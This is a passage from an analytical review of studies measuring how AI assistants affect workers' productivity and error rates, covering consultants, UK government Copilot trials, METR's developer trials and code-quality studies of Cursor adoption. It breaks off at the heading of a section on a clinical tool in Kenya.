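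In a comment on the persuasion study, Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, also doubts that the case has a "correct" answer and notes that the model dates from 2023. The first objection seems weak to me for the experiment as a whole, because 84.5 percent of consultants without AI chose the same one of three brands. The evidence must therefore point to that brand fairly clearly, at least to people with BCG's training.

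The age of the model matters more. Models released since 2023 are far more capable and may well solve the Kleding case, so an evaluator who wants to repeat the experiment has to find new failures each time the tool changes. Better models should make such failures rarer, but people may also look for them less and so miss a larger share. A model that is better at doing a job alone is also not always better at helping with it. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared models in both roles on seven tasks. The model that did best alone was not the best helper on five of them, and on three tasks, work done without guidance ranked above work done with guidance from any model.

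### Data science with ChatGPT, and five questions without it

The second experiment took place in March and April 2024. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, randomised 986 BCG consultants, most of whom said they had no coding experience. Half got ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and training in using it for technical problems. The other half got training in using Google search and programming websites such as Stack Overflow. Only 573 people began the experiment and 487 completed it, with similar losses in both groups. BCG employed several of the researchers, another worked for OpenAI, and BCG paid Wiles as a consultant during the experiment.

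Each consultant did two of three tasks, chosen at random, with 90 minutes for each. One task was to write Python code that cleaned and combined two sets of customer data. Another was to build a model that predicted football results. The third tested statistical understanding, partly by having people correct an AI's advice. The *Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton* includes a question in which consultants had to judge whether the steps were in the right order in a plan, presented as ChatGPT's, for predicting which couples took out a mortgage.

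*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper, compares the consultants' results with those of 44 BCG data scientists who did the tasks without AI. On coding, consultants without ChatGPT scored 63 percentage points below the data scientists, and those with it scored 14 below. The gaps were 32 and 12 points on statistics, and 43 and 26 on prediction. With ChatGPT, consultants who could already code came within about 5 points of the data scientists on coding and statistics.

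These are large gains, but the coding score gives credit for each of ten steps done correctly. Only five consultants with ChatGPT got everything right, out of about 167 who submitted the task, and nobody without it did. Getting nine steps right may be of little use to a client who needs the right list of customers. GPT-4 Turbo, a related model, graded the free-text answers and might favour text that ChatGPT helped to write, although a data scientist checked the grading.

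ChatGPT could not solve these tasks alone, just as GPT-4 could not solve the brand case, yet here people did better with the AI. The difference is probably in what they could do without it. Most consultants could solve the brand case themselves, so following the AI often meant giving up a right answer for a wrong one. Few could write Python, so a partly correct program was better than what they would have produced. A task that the AI gets wrong therefore tests overreliance well only if the people taking the test can do it themselves.

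After several hours of work that ChatGPT could not do alone, its users became worse at judging its limits. Wiles and colleagues showed both groups seven problems and asked how likely GPT-4 was to solve each one. For the four it could not solve, which included choosing the best move in noughts and crosses, the ChatGPT group's estimates were 5 to 10 points higher than the other group's. People who were overconfident about ChatGPT before the experiment still gained a lot from it, so misplaced confidence did little damage on the experiment's tasks.

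Finally, everyone answered five technical questions after being told not to use ChatGPT. These included how to filter rows of data in Python and the probability of three heads in three coin tosses. The ChatGPT group did no better than the others, even on questions related to the tasks they had just done. The earlier version of the paper concluded that people retained "little to no knowledge". The later version reports only that the researchers found no evidence of a lasting advantage, which is closer to what they measured.

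The comparison group had also spent hours on the same kinds of task, and could learn from training and the web. If both groups learned equally, their scores would look the same as if neither had learned anything. The test also had only five questions. With 487 people, the margin of error on each question is about 9 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest gain. Someone can also know the answer to a coin problem without having learned any data science.

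This result does not show deskilling, because most of these consultants had no data-science skill to lose, and three hours is a short time to learn one by any method. The support agents who stayed faster during outages had used their assistant for weeks on recurring problems, whereas the consultants did each task only once. To find out whether consultants can learn data science this way, a firm would need to test them again after months of such projects and compare them with colleagues who learned without ChatGPT.

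## Office assistants: self-reported savings against measured work

In the Boston Consulting Group experiments, everyone did the same few tasks, so the researchers could mark the answers. Ordinary office work is harder to mark because everyone is doing something different, and most evaluators of office assistants have relied on users' own reports instead. Many of these evaluations concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI assistant in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook (email) and Teams (meetings). It can summarise a meeting, draft an email or search a worker's files. Microsoft kept changing the product, but much of the difference between the results comes from how the evaluators chose participants and what they measured.

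Three British evaluations cover the winter of 2024–25. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies. Two of those bodies also published their own evaluations: the Department for Business and Trade in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). Researchers at Microsoft have also run randomized experiments. Dillon and colleagues compared workers with and without Copilot. Farach, Cambon and colleagues compared two ways of using it in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (2026).

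| Evaluation | Who got Copilot | Whose results count | Result | Measure of quality | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies | 7,115 users; no comparison group | 26 minutes a day saved, by users' estimates | Users' opinions | Users' comments |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 volunteers and nominees | 1,716 users, 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day less, from self-reports | Satisfaction with own work | Users' ratings of meeting notes; interviews |
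| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 staff: about 70% volunteers, 30% random | 300 diaries, 11 observed sessions | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 lost per task | Blind scores in the observed sessions | 22% noticed false information; accuracy scores |
| Dillon and colleagues | A random half of 7,137 workers | Software logs for both halves | 1.3 hours a week less on email | None | None |
| Farach and colleagues | All 388 participants | 164 documents from 194 pairs | Lower scores with a set protocol | An AI model's score out of 22 | None |

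### Savings that users estimated

The Government Digital Service's trial ran for three months, to the end of December 2024. Near the end, 7,115 of the 20,000 users (36 percent) answered a survey. They chose a band for the time Copilot saved them each day, from under 5 minutes to more than an hour. The analysts gave each band its middle value, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes a day, which they calculated would come to 13 days over a full working year.

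To answer such a question, a user has to estimate how long the work would have taken without Copilot, and a trial with software developers found that people can be badly wrong about this. The people who answered were probably the keener users. Only 2 percent of them had never used Copilot, whereas usage logs showed that about 20 percent of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If the people who didn't answer saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes.

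Usage at the Department for Business and Trade also makes 26 minutes a day look high for a typical licence holder. Microsoft's dashboard recorded about 1.1 Copilot actions per person per working day there, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes to reach that figure.

The survey asked people how effective Copilot was and how they would feel about losing it, and 82 percent did not want to go back to working without it. Nobody checked their work, so the only evidence about wrong output comes from comments and focus groups, in which some users worried about incorrect information or about depending on AI for critical thinking. The Government Digital Service warns readers to consider self-reported savings alongside other research, and says it could not identify how people spent the time they saved.

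Staff reported much larger savings in an Australian government trial that gave Copilot to about 7,600 people in more than 60 agencies in the first half of 2024. They said it saved them an average of an hour a day, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024). The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* attributes the saving to a few tasks, such as summarising and writing first drafts, and adds that 61 percent of survey respondents thought their work had improved. The Australian Centre for Evaluation (2025) surveyed both managers and users in the Treasury's part of the trial, which involved 218 staff for 14 weeks. Only about a quarter of participants said they were using Copilot frequently by the end, according to IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results*.

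### A comparison group but no baseline

The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed staff with and without Copilot. It gave licences to head-office staff on a first-come, first-served basis, often after a manager or colleague had nominated them. In February 2025, 48 percent of these users answered a survey. In March, the department wrote to 9,300 randomly chosen staff without licences, matched to the users by grade and business area, and 27 percent answered. Both groups estimated how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information.

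The published saving of 19 minutes depends heavily on adjusting for interest in AI. Without any adjustment, users reported spending 10 minutes less than non-users. Adjusting for grade, age, job, health and similar factors changed this only to 11 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 9–14. Adding interest in AI raised the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of 17–22. The two intervals don't overlap because a confidence interval accounts for chance in who was sampled but not for the choice of what to adjust for.

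The department argues that people who are keen on AI spend longer on these tasks anyway, so keen users should be compared with keen non-users. That may be right, but nobody asked about interest before the trial. Users had to recall in February how interested they were when they first heard about Copilot, and by then 95 percent of them were satisfied with it. If liking the tool made them overestimate their earlier interest, the adjustment could distort the estimate instead of correcting it. A short survey before the licences went out would have solved this problem. It could also have recorded how long people already spent on each task, allowing a difference-in-differences analysis.

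The 19-minute figure also appears to be an average per task, not a daily total. The department's estimates for eight separate tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, with an average of 19 and a total of 155. Someone who did all eight tasks every day would save over two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe when only 30 percent of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour. So it would be a mistake to read the 19 minutes as a stricter estimate of the same saving as the Government Digital Service's 26 minutes.

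"Quality" here means how satisfied people were with their own work over the past three months. Users scored about half a point higher than non-users on a seven-point scale. These scores are as weak a guide to errors as customers' ratings were in the support studies. In the same survey, 85 percent of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes good or very good. People who attended the meeting can judge accuracy reasonably well, but those who read the notes because they missed it mostly can't.

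In interviews, users said they reviewed Copilot's output and corrected irrelevant content or the occasional nonsense sentence. Before the trial, the Department for Work and Pensions had listed overreliance as a risk when it set out how Copilot might affect work, but none of its eleven planned statistical tests measured it.

### Diaries and observed tasks at the business department

The Department for Business and Trade had fewer users but collected better evidence. It gave about 700 of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff, balanced by grade and part of the department. The pilot was still not a randomised trial, because the department collected no diaries from similar staff without licences. Of the 300 people who provided usable diaries, only 18 percent were from the randomly chosen group. Roughly one in six of the people chosen at random provided a usable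 diary, compared with one in three volunteers. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but that is weak evidence about the randomly chosen people who never returned a diary.

For one week in November 2024, participants recorded each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts then counted the time spent as a loss if the participant threw away Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was there, a correction most evaluations leave out. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and image generation went from 1.5 hours saved to half an hour lost. The correction may undervalue new tasks, since some were presumably worth doing, but it shows how much a saving can depend on whether anyone needed the work.

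In the diary entries, Copilot did best on drafting documents, saving 1.3 hours per task, and worst on scheduling, losing 0.6 hours. The scheduling figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 14 entries. The Government Digital Service's users reported saving 9 minutes on scheduling meetings, and the Department for Work and Pensions estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The three scheduling figures use different units, but the first shows a loss of time and the other two show savings.

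Because people might misjudge how long their own work takes, the department also watched 11 staff do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Some analysed a made-up dataset in Excel and put the results on a PowerPoint slide. Others summarised two reports and wrote an email about them. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the work from 1 to 5.

| Task | Saving per task in diaries | Observed minutes, with / without Copilot | Accuracy, with / without | Quality, with / without |
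|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 0.8 hours | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 0.6 hours | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 0 hours | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |

Copilot users did better work on the written tasks and finished the summary in less than a third of the time. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, although diary keepers had reported saving time on data analysis. They made the slide almost 8 minutes faster, but it was much less accurate, which would not have shown up in a pilot that measured only time.

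These scores come from two or three people per group at most, so a single weak Excel user could have produced the gap. (An average of 1.5 can't come from three whole-number scores, so one result may be missing.) The slide and the spreadsheet are not independent evidence, because a mistake in the analysis would probably reappear on the slide. The Department for Business and Trade rightly advises caution, but it also concludes that the sessions show similar trends to the diaries and that self-report bias therefore had only a small effect. That conclusion seems too strong, because the sessions and diaries conflict on two of the four tasks. The sessions are most useful as an inexpensive method that another employer could repeat with a hundred people.

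In the diaries, users also reported whether they had seen hallucinations, meaning false or misleading information presented as fact. Of the 300, 22 percent said they had, 43 percent said they hadn't, and most of the rest were unsure or didn't answer. The 22 percent includes only people who noticed a hallucination, so it doesn't measure how often errors occurred.

Answers about checking are ambiguous too. Users reported spending less time checking in 51 percent of the cases where they wrote an email with Copilot, and in 48 percent of those where they used it to transcribe or summarise a meeting. The drafts may have had fewer errors, or people may have looked less carefully. Some interviewees admitted they did not check everything, particularly if nobody else would see it. An evaluator could settle this by comparing a sample of the summaries with the recordings.

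The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive, but the evaluation could hardly have detected a rise. Productivity was not one of its main aims, so it collected little data on output, and it had no measurements from before the pilot. Six colleagues without Copilot, interviewed for the evaluation, had not seen any improvement in the people using it. Some users said they put the time they saved into strategic work or training. Others took a lunchtime walk, which may be good for them but would not increase the amount of work done.

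When the pilot ended, some users who lost their licences said they found it hard to readjust. Without scores from before the pilot, the department could not tell whether these users had lost skill or just disliked doing tedious work again.

### Random assignment and software logs

In a study by Dillon and colleagues, 66 large firms recruited workers between September 2023 and October 2024, and a random selection of them received Copilot for six months. The volunteers may have been unusually keen, but this applied equally to both groups. The researchers measured time using logs from Microsoft's software, including several months from before the experiment, instead of relying on workers' own reports. Some people in the comparison group obtained licences anyway, and anyone could use ChatGPT, so the study may somewhat underestimate Copilot's effects.

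Workers offered Copilot spent 1.3 hours a week less on email than the comparison group, from a starting average of 11.7 hours. This intention-to-treat effect is about 15 minutes per working day. For people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, the estimate is 3.6 hours a week, assuming that lighter users saved nothing. So at least some of the time that office workers report saving is probably real. The logs may overstate the savings, however, because they seem to count short gaps between emails as email time. A worker who starts handling email in batches could therefore appear to save more time than she does, and Copilot users did concentrate their email into fewer sessions.

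The logs did not show workers doing more or different work with that time. They replied to about as many email conversations as before, spent as long in meetings and completed about as many documents. They did complete 0.012 more documents a week with colleagues, or about one more every 83 weeks. The estimate for all documents is less precise because only 2,525 people used Word regularly. Its 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 2 percent to a rise of about 10 percent, so a modest increase could have gone undetected. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox straight away, but need agreement from colleagues, few of whom had Copilot, to change meetings or responsibilities.

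The researchers never saw the content of any work, so the experiment provides no evidence about accuracy. An email with the wrong delivery date counts as one reply, just like a correct one. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) covers an earlier stage of the same experiment, when it included 56 firms. Workers with Copilot answered as many email conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat faster. The paper reasonably treats this as a sign that they were not ignoring work, but they could still have missed details in the emails they answered.

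Faster completion is hard to interpret for the same reason. Jointly written documents took an average of 288 hours from creation to completion, and workers offered Copilot finished them about 42 hours sooner. They may have handled their colleagues' edits more efficiently or read them less closely. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though Dillon and colleagues state that the company reviewed the paper only for privacy and left the results to them.

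### A protocol that went with worse documents

Farach and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, tested whether prescribing a way to use Copilot improves the quality of people's work. At a one-day training event at the clothing retailer Gap Inc., they put 388 employees into 194 pairs and gave each pair 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in its part of the business. Everyone had Copilot. Half the pairs, chosen at random, worked however they liked. The other half had to meet on Teams, discuss the plan aloud and then ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript.

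An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, graded the plans. Pairs who worked as they liked averaged 15.6 out of 22, while those with the protocol averaged 10.7. Of the protocol pairs, 27 percent produced no document, compared with 4 percent of the others. This could bias the comparison, since the pairs who didn't finish might have written especially good or bad plans. To check, the researchers removed enough of the best or worst plans from the free-working group to even out the numbers, and the gap stayed between 3.3 and 7.0 points. This check assumes that the protocol stopped some pairs from finishing but did not help any pair to finish.

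Timing is a bigger weakness. All the free-working pairs worked in the morning and all the protocol pairs in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues note that the gap between the groups is about three times as large as the biggest time-of-day effects in psychological studies. But those studies are about tiredness and body clocks, and an overloaded network or a disorganised room could also have disrupted the afternoon session. Of the 62 protocol pairs with usable information, 23 could not meet online at all and 17 met but used Copilot separately. If the connection was worse in the afternoon, some of the failure was due to the session rather than the protocol. The 22 pairs who followed the instructions still averaged only 12.5, but they were not a random selection.

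The grading has problems too. The AI grader gave longer documents higher scores, and the free-working pairs wrote an average of 740 words, compared with 454. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. Human graders who scored a sample ranked the plans in a similar order but often disagreed with each other. The scoring scheme also did not test whether the plans were true. For example, it gave credit for naming a specific system or stakeholder, so a plausible name that Copilot made up might earn the same credit as a real one.

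In the afternoon, pairs used a procedure that sounds like careful teamwork, and they apparently wrote worse plans. Every pair worked with Copilot, so the experiment doesn't show that Copilot made anyone's work worse. It does give employers a reason to test a procedure before making it mandatory.

A second task, which people did alone, compared ordinary Copilot training with training that presented AI as a "thought partner". The scores were nearly useless because 68 percent of the documents received full marks. The average was 18.1 out of 20 with the thought-partner training and 17.3 with the ordinary training, a difference that could easily be chance. More people with the thought-partner training got full marks, but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the scores. Also, 55 percent of the thought-partner group had submitted nothing, compared with 37 percent of the other group.

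After the first task, both groups filled in a questionnaire about how productive they felt, how confident they were in the result and how much Copilot had helped. Their answers did not clearly differ. On a five-point scale, the protocol pairs rated the experience at 3.5 and the others at 3.4, although the grader had scored the two groups' plans five points apart.

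## Software developers: a trial that lost its comparison group

Office workers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, and the best evidence of this comes from software developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared what developers believed about AI with how long their work took. When it tried to repeat the trial later in 2025 with newer tools, many developers no longer wanted to do the AI-free work that the comparison required.

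### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, which used the AI tools of February to June 2025. The 16 participants developed open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose randomly, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI for each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor whose AI can search and change a project's files. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

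Developers described each task before the coin toss, so AI could not influence which tasks counted. The design also gave some protection against careless work, because another developer usually reviewed the finished code and the time spent on corrections after the review counted towards the total. Reviewers could still miss mistakes, and nobody planted errors to measure how many they caught.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. An employer that ran this as a pilot and measured the result only by questionnaire would have reported a substantial saving.

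Screen recordings help explain the extra time. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing requests, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. These developers were clearly checking the AI's work, unlike many of the consultants who chose the wrong brand on GPT-4's advice. But the high rejection rate doesn't prove that they judged the suggestions well, because nobody recorded how many of the rejected ones were right.

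Becker and colleagues caution that the result applies to experts working on large projects they know well, where AI has the least to add. The trial also could not detect harms that build up slowly, because each developer did tasks both with and without AI on the same project. Developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour of predicted work when they could use AI. If some of that code was needlessly complicated, it would slow down later tasks of both kinds, and the comparison would not change.

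The 19 percent slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025, so it is not a reliable estimate of how current tools affect developers' speed.

### A second trial with too little work done without AI

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned that the data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

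For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new ones, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects people who presented the first estimate as a proven 18 percent boost.

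The main problem was that developers kept themselves or some of their tasks out of the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that they expected to take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Random assignment can't correct for this self-selection, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit.

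METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. METR believes they refused mainly because they expected more from AI than before, but the pay and the tools changed at the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects.

After the coin toss, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the longest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was, and AI's advantage would look too small. Time was also hard to record when developers used agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, because developers often did something else while an agent worked. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slower than counting only the time spent giving instructions and checking results. Some developers also said the quality of their code,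 or the amount of testing and documentation, differed with and without AI, so the trial was not always comparing times for the same work.

METR infers that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain, because the missing developers and tasks were the ones expected to benefit most from AI. This inference depends on developers knowing where AI helps most. In the first trial they misjudged its average effect by about 40 percentage points, though they may still have been able to tell which tasks would benefit more. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, and right to think that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but its data give little indication of how much more.

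The missing tasks limit what the trial can show about errors as well as speed. Developers presumably held back the tasks they most wanted to give to AI, and people are more likely to accept wrong output when they hand over a whole task. Even if METR had checked every finished task for mistakes, it would have missed many of those where overreliance was most likely.

### What a refusal to work without AI can mean

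The blog post that corrects the 18 percent claim also says that developers had become so reliant on AI that they would not work without it, which is one possible reading. A developer in the trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That could mean that working with AI is faster, that the developer had lost the habit of working without it, or both.

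Suppose one developer needs ten hours to do a job without AI and four with it. She may refuse to do it without AI even though she is as skilled as ever. A second developer used to need six hours without AI, but after a year of relying on it he needs ten, and he also takes four with it. Both have the same reason to refuse, and a trial would measure a saving of six hours for each. But the second developer is only two hours faster with AI than he used to be without it. The other four hours of his measured saving come from his loss of skill.

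People may also prefer AI because it makes work easier. In the first trial, some developers said that using AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor although it had apparently slowed them down. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median participant said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence of the tools' value. Either of the two developers above might give the same answer.

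The two trials can't show whether the ten returning developers became slower at working without AI between early and late 2025. They worked without AI in both trials, but on different tasks, and the first trial adjusted for difficulty using developers' own predictions of how long tasks would take. A developer who had become slower and knew it would predict longer times, and the adjustment would hide the decline. To detect it, METR would have needed to give the same people comparable set tasks without AI both times.

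### Three company experiments that counted finished work

Comparison groups were already hard to maintain before METR's trials. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that at the time mostly suggested how to complete the code someone was typing. (Microsoft 365 Copilot is a different product.) The main outcome was the number of pull requests, or sets of changes submitted for colleagues to review and add to the project, that a developer completed each week.

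| Experiment | Dates | Developers | Change in pull requests among users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | 1,746 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | July – Dec 2023 | 320 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | Sept – Oct 2023 | 3,054 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | | 4,867 | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. Copilot probably increased the number of pull requests, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. The *Management Science* version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* also notes that the results vary between experiments. Accenture abandoned another experiment after laying off 42 percent of the participants. Including that experiment, with assumptions about who used Copilot, lowers the combined estimate to 21 percent.

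These figures are for developers who used Copilot because the company offered it, so they are higher than the intention-to-treat effects. They also assume that the offer had no effect on developers who ignored it.

Take-up was slow and incomplete. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5 percent, but by April so many people in the comparison group were asking for Copilot that the company ended the experiment early and gave them access. The experiment officially lasted eight months, but there was a large difference in use between the two groups for only about two months. At the electronics manufacturer, everyone had access within about six weeks of the first invitations.

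Cui and colleagues had only limited data on quality. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10 percent among Copilot users, which either better code or less careful reviewing could explain. Other indicators, such as the number of reviewers' comments, were too noisy to interpret. At Accenture, developers compiled their code much more often, and the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17 percent, or roughly 9 percentage points from a starting rate of about half. Developers may have been accepting suggestions and then compiling to see whether they worked. Compiling shows developers some errors, but the success rate doesn't capture errors in code that compiles, such as a wrong tax calculation.

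None of the companies tested how well developers worked without Copilot after using it, and everyone could use it once the experiments ended. At Microsoft, people in the comparison group asked for the tool during the experiment. By the time of METR's second trial, developers were declining to take part.

### Open-source projects after adopting Cursor

Experiments that count or time individual tasks can miss what happens to a project as AI-written code accumulates. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They identified these projects by a Cursor settings file in their public code, and dated adoption from when someone first added it.

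Projects that adopt a new tool may already be growing faster than others, so the researchers used propensity score matching to find comparable projects. They estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor in a given month from its age and past activity, including month-by-month changes over the previous half year. They then matched each adopter with three projects that had a similar estimated probability and the same main programming language but had not visibly adopted Cursor. Some projects were matched with several adopters, and the comparison group had 1,380 projects. A difference-in-differences analysis then compared how the two groups changed.

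| Outcome | Average change after adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines of code added | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Warnings from an automated code checker | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | −2% to +17% |
| Code complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |

These intervals also come from the published standard errors. The averages include an early burst of output. Commits rose by 55 percent in the first month and about 15 percent in the second, and lines added rose several-fold in the first month. After two months, neither was clearly higher than in the comparison projects. But the increases in warnings and complexity lasted. Complexity here is a score for how hard code is to follow, based on features such as conditions inside other conditions.

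He and colleagues suggest that the messier code slowed down later work. By their own estimates, this can't be the whole explanation, because complexity would have to roughly triple, or warnings increase fivefold, to cancel out the gain from Cursor. They think many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Output remained higher in months when someone was still editing the Cursor settings, which fits this explanation. But people are more likely to edit settings in months when they are busy with the project.

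Some teams may also have installed Cursor because they were about to write a large new feature. They would then have produced a burst of code and returned to normal whichever tool they used, and the larger program would have contained more warnings and more complexity. Matching on past activity can't identify a team's plans. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only months in which projects were active, the pattern was weaker but still there. This makes abandoned projects a less likely explanation for the fade, but it doesn't rule out a planned burst of work.

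The size of the increase in complexity is also uncertain. In a second analysis, which followed how output, project size and code quality affected one another over time, Cursor raised complexity by only 9 percent and had no clear effect on warnings. He and colleagues conclude that much of the increase in warnings came from projects having more code. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the first analysis, which already controlled for lines of code.

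Both groups were contaminated. The comparison projects could include Cursor users, because developers can use Cursor without publishing a settings file, and 382 of the 806 adopters showed signs that they might also use other AI tools. The study therefore estimates the effect of visibly adopting Cursor compared with whatever mixture of tools the other projects used. The effects were larger among adopters with no sign of other AI tools, so contamination probably reduced the estimated effects. Most projects were also small, with a median of three contributors, and many would have had less review than a company requires.

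Even with these weaknesses, the study follows projects for long enough to show that the added complexity in the code remains after the benefit has faded. The study did not test developers' skill or count actual bugs, but complicated code makes errors harder for a reviewer to catch. The added complexity may matter less if AI systems also take over maintenance, since the complexity score was designed for code that people write and read.

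### Newer tools and what to compare them with

More recent tools may have a longer-lasting effect on output. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using two such agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, around January 2026. Over the next 16 weeks, early adopters completed 24 percent more pull requests (interval 15 to 34 percent) than the researchers expected from the output of engineers who used neither agent. The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a drop that could be due to chance.

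Engineers chose whether to adopt the agents. The researchers checked for existing differences by testing for an effect as if adoption had happened in October 2025, and found none. This is reassuring, but adopters could still have begun busier projects in January. The study also found that engineers completed 50 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one. That comparison is weaker because a week spent in meetings reduces both an engineer's use of the agent and the amount of code they finish.

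Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast the lasting gain they found with the brief one in the Cursor study. But they did not measure code quality, so their results don't contradict the finding that complexity and warnings stayed high. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. More code may not mean more finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

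The numbers are even larger in METR's survey of technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts these figures, partly because only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded. It also examined seven people who claimed some of the largest gains in value. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

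Randomised trials could check such claims, but METR expects them to become more expensive as doing the same tasks without AI takes relatively more effort. It has considered paying developers more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none. The second option would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but would make the keenest AI users even harder to recruit.

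In a pilot reported in November 2026, METR compared two AI models instead (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Setting the task prevented people from choosing jobs that suited AI, and nobody had to work without it. Because everyone used AI, the pilot can measure how much the newer model adds but can't show whether the participants' unaided performance has changed.

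Some researchers still collect work done without AI. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared engineers' work with and without an AI agent during two days set aside at a company. The agent did not help the engineers complete more tasks, finish them faster or produce software that worked better. Many had little experience with agents. By the second day, the code written with the agent was closer in quality and readability to the code written without it, but most of the gap in how well it worked remained. The paper calls for longer studies of how results change as people gain experience.

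## Primary care in Kenya: better records, no clear change in patient outcomes

None of the software studies followed a mistake to the person it affected. Two studies of AI Consult, a medical tool used in Kenya, come closer, because doctors checked clinicians' records for errors and researchers collected patients' reports by telephone. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its electronic patient record. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor.

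### How AI Consult checks a visit

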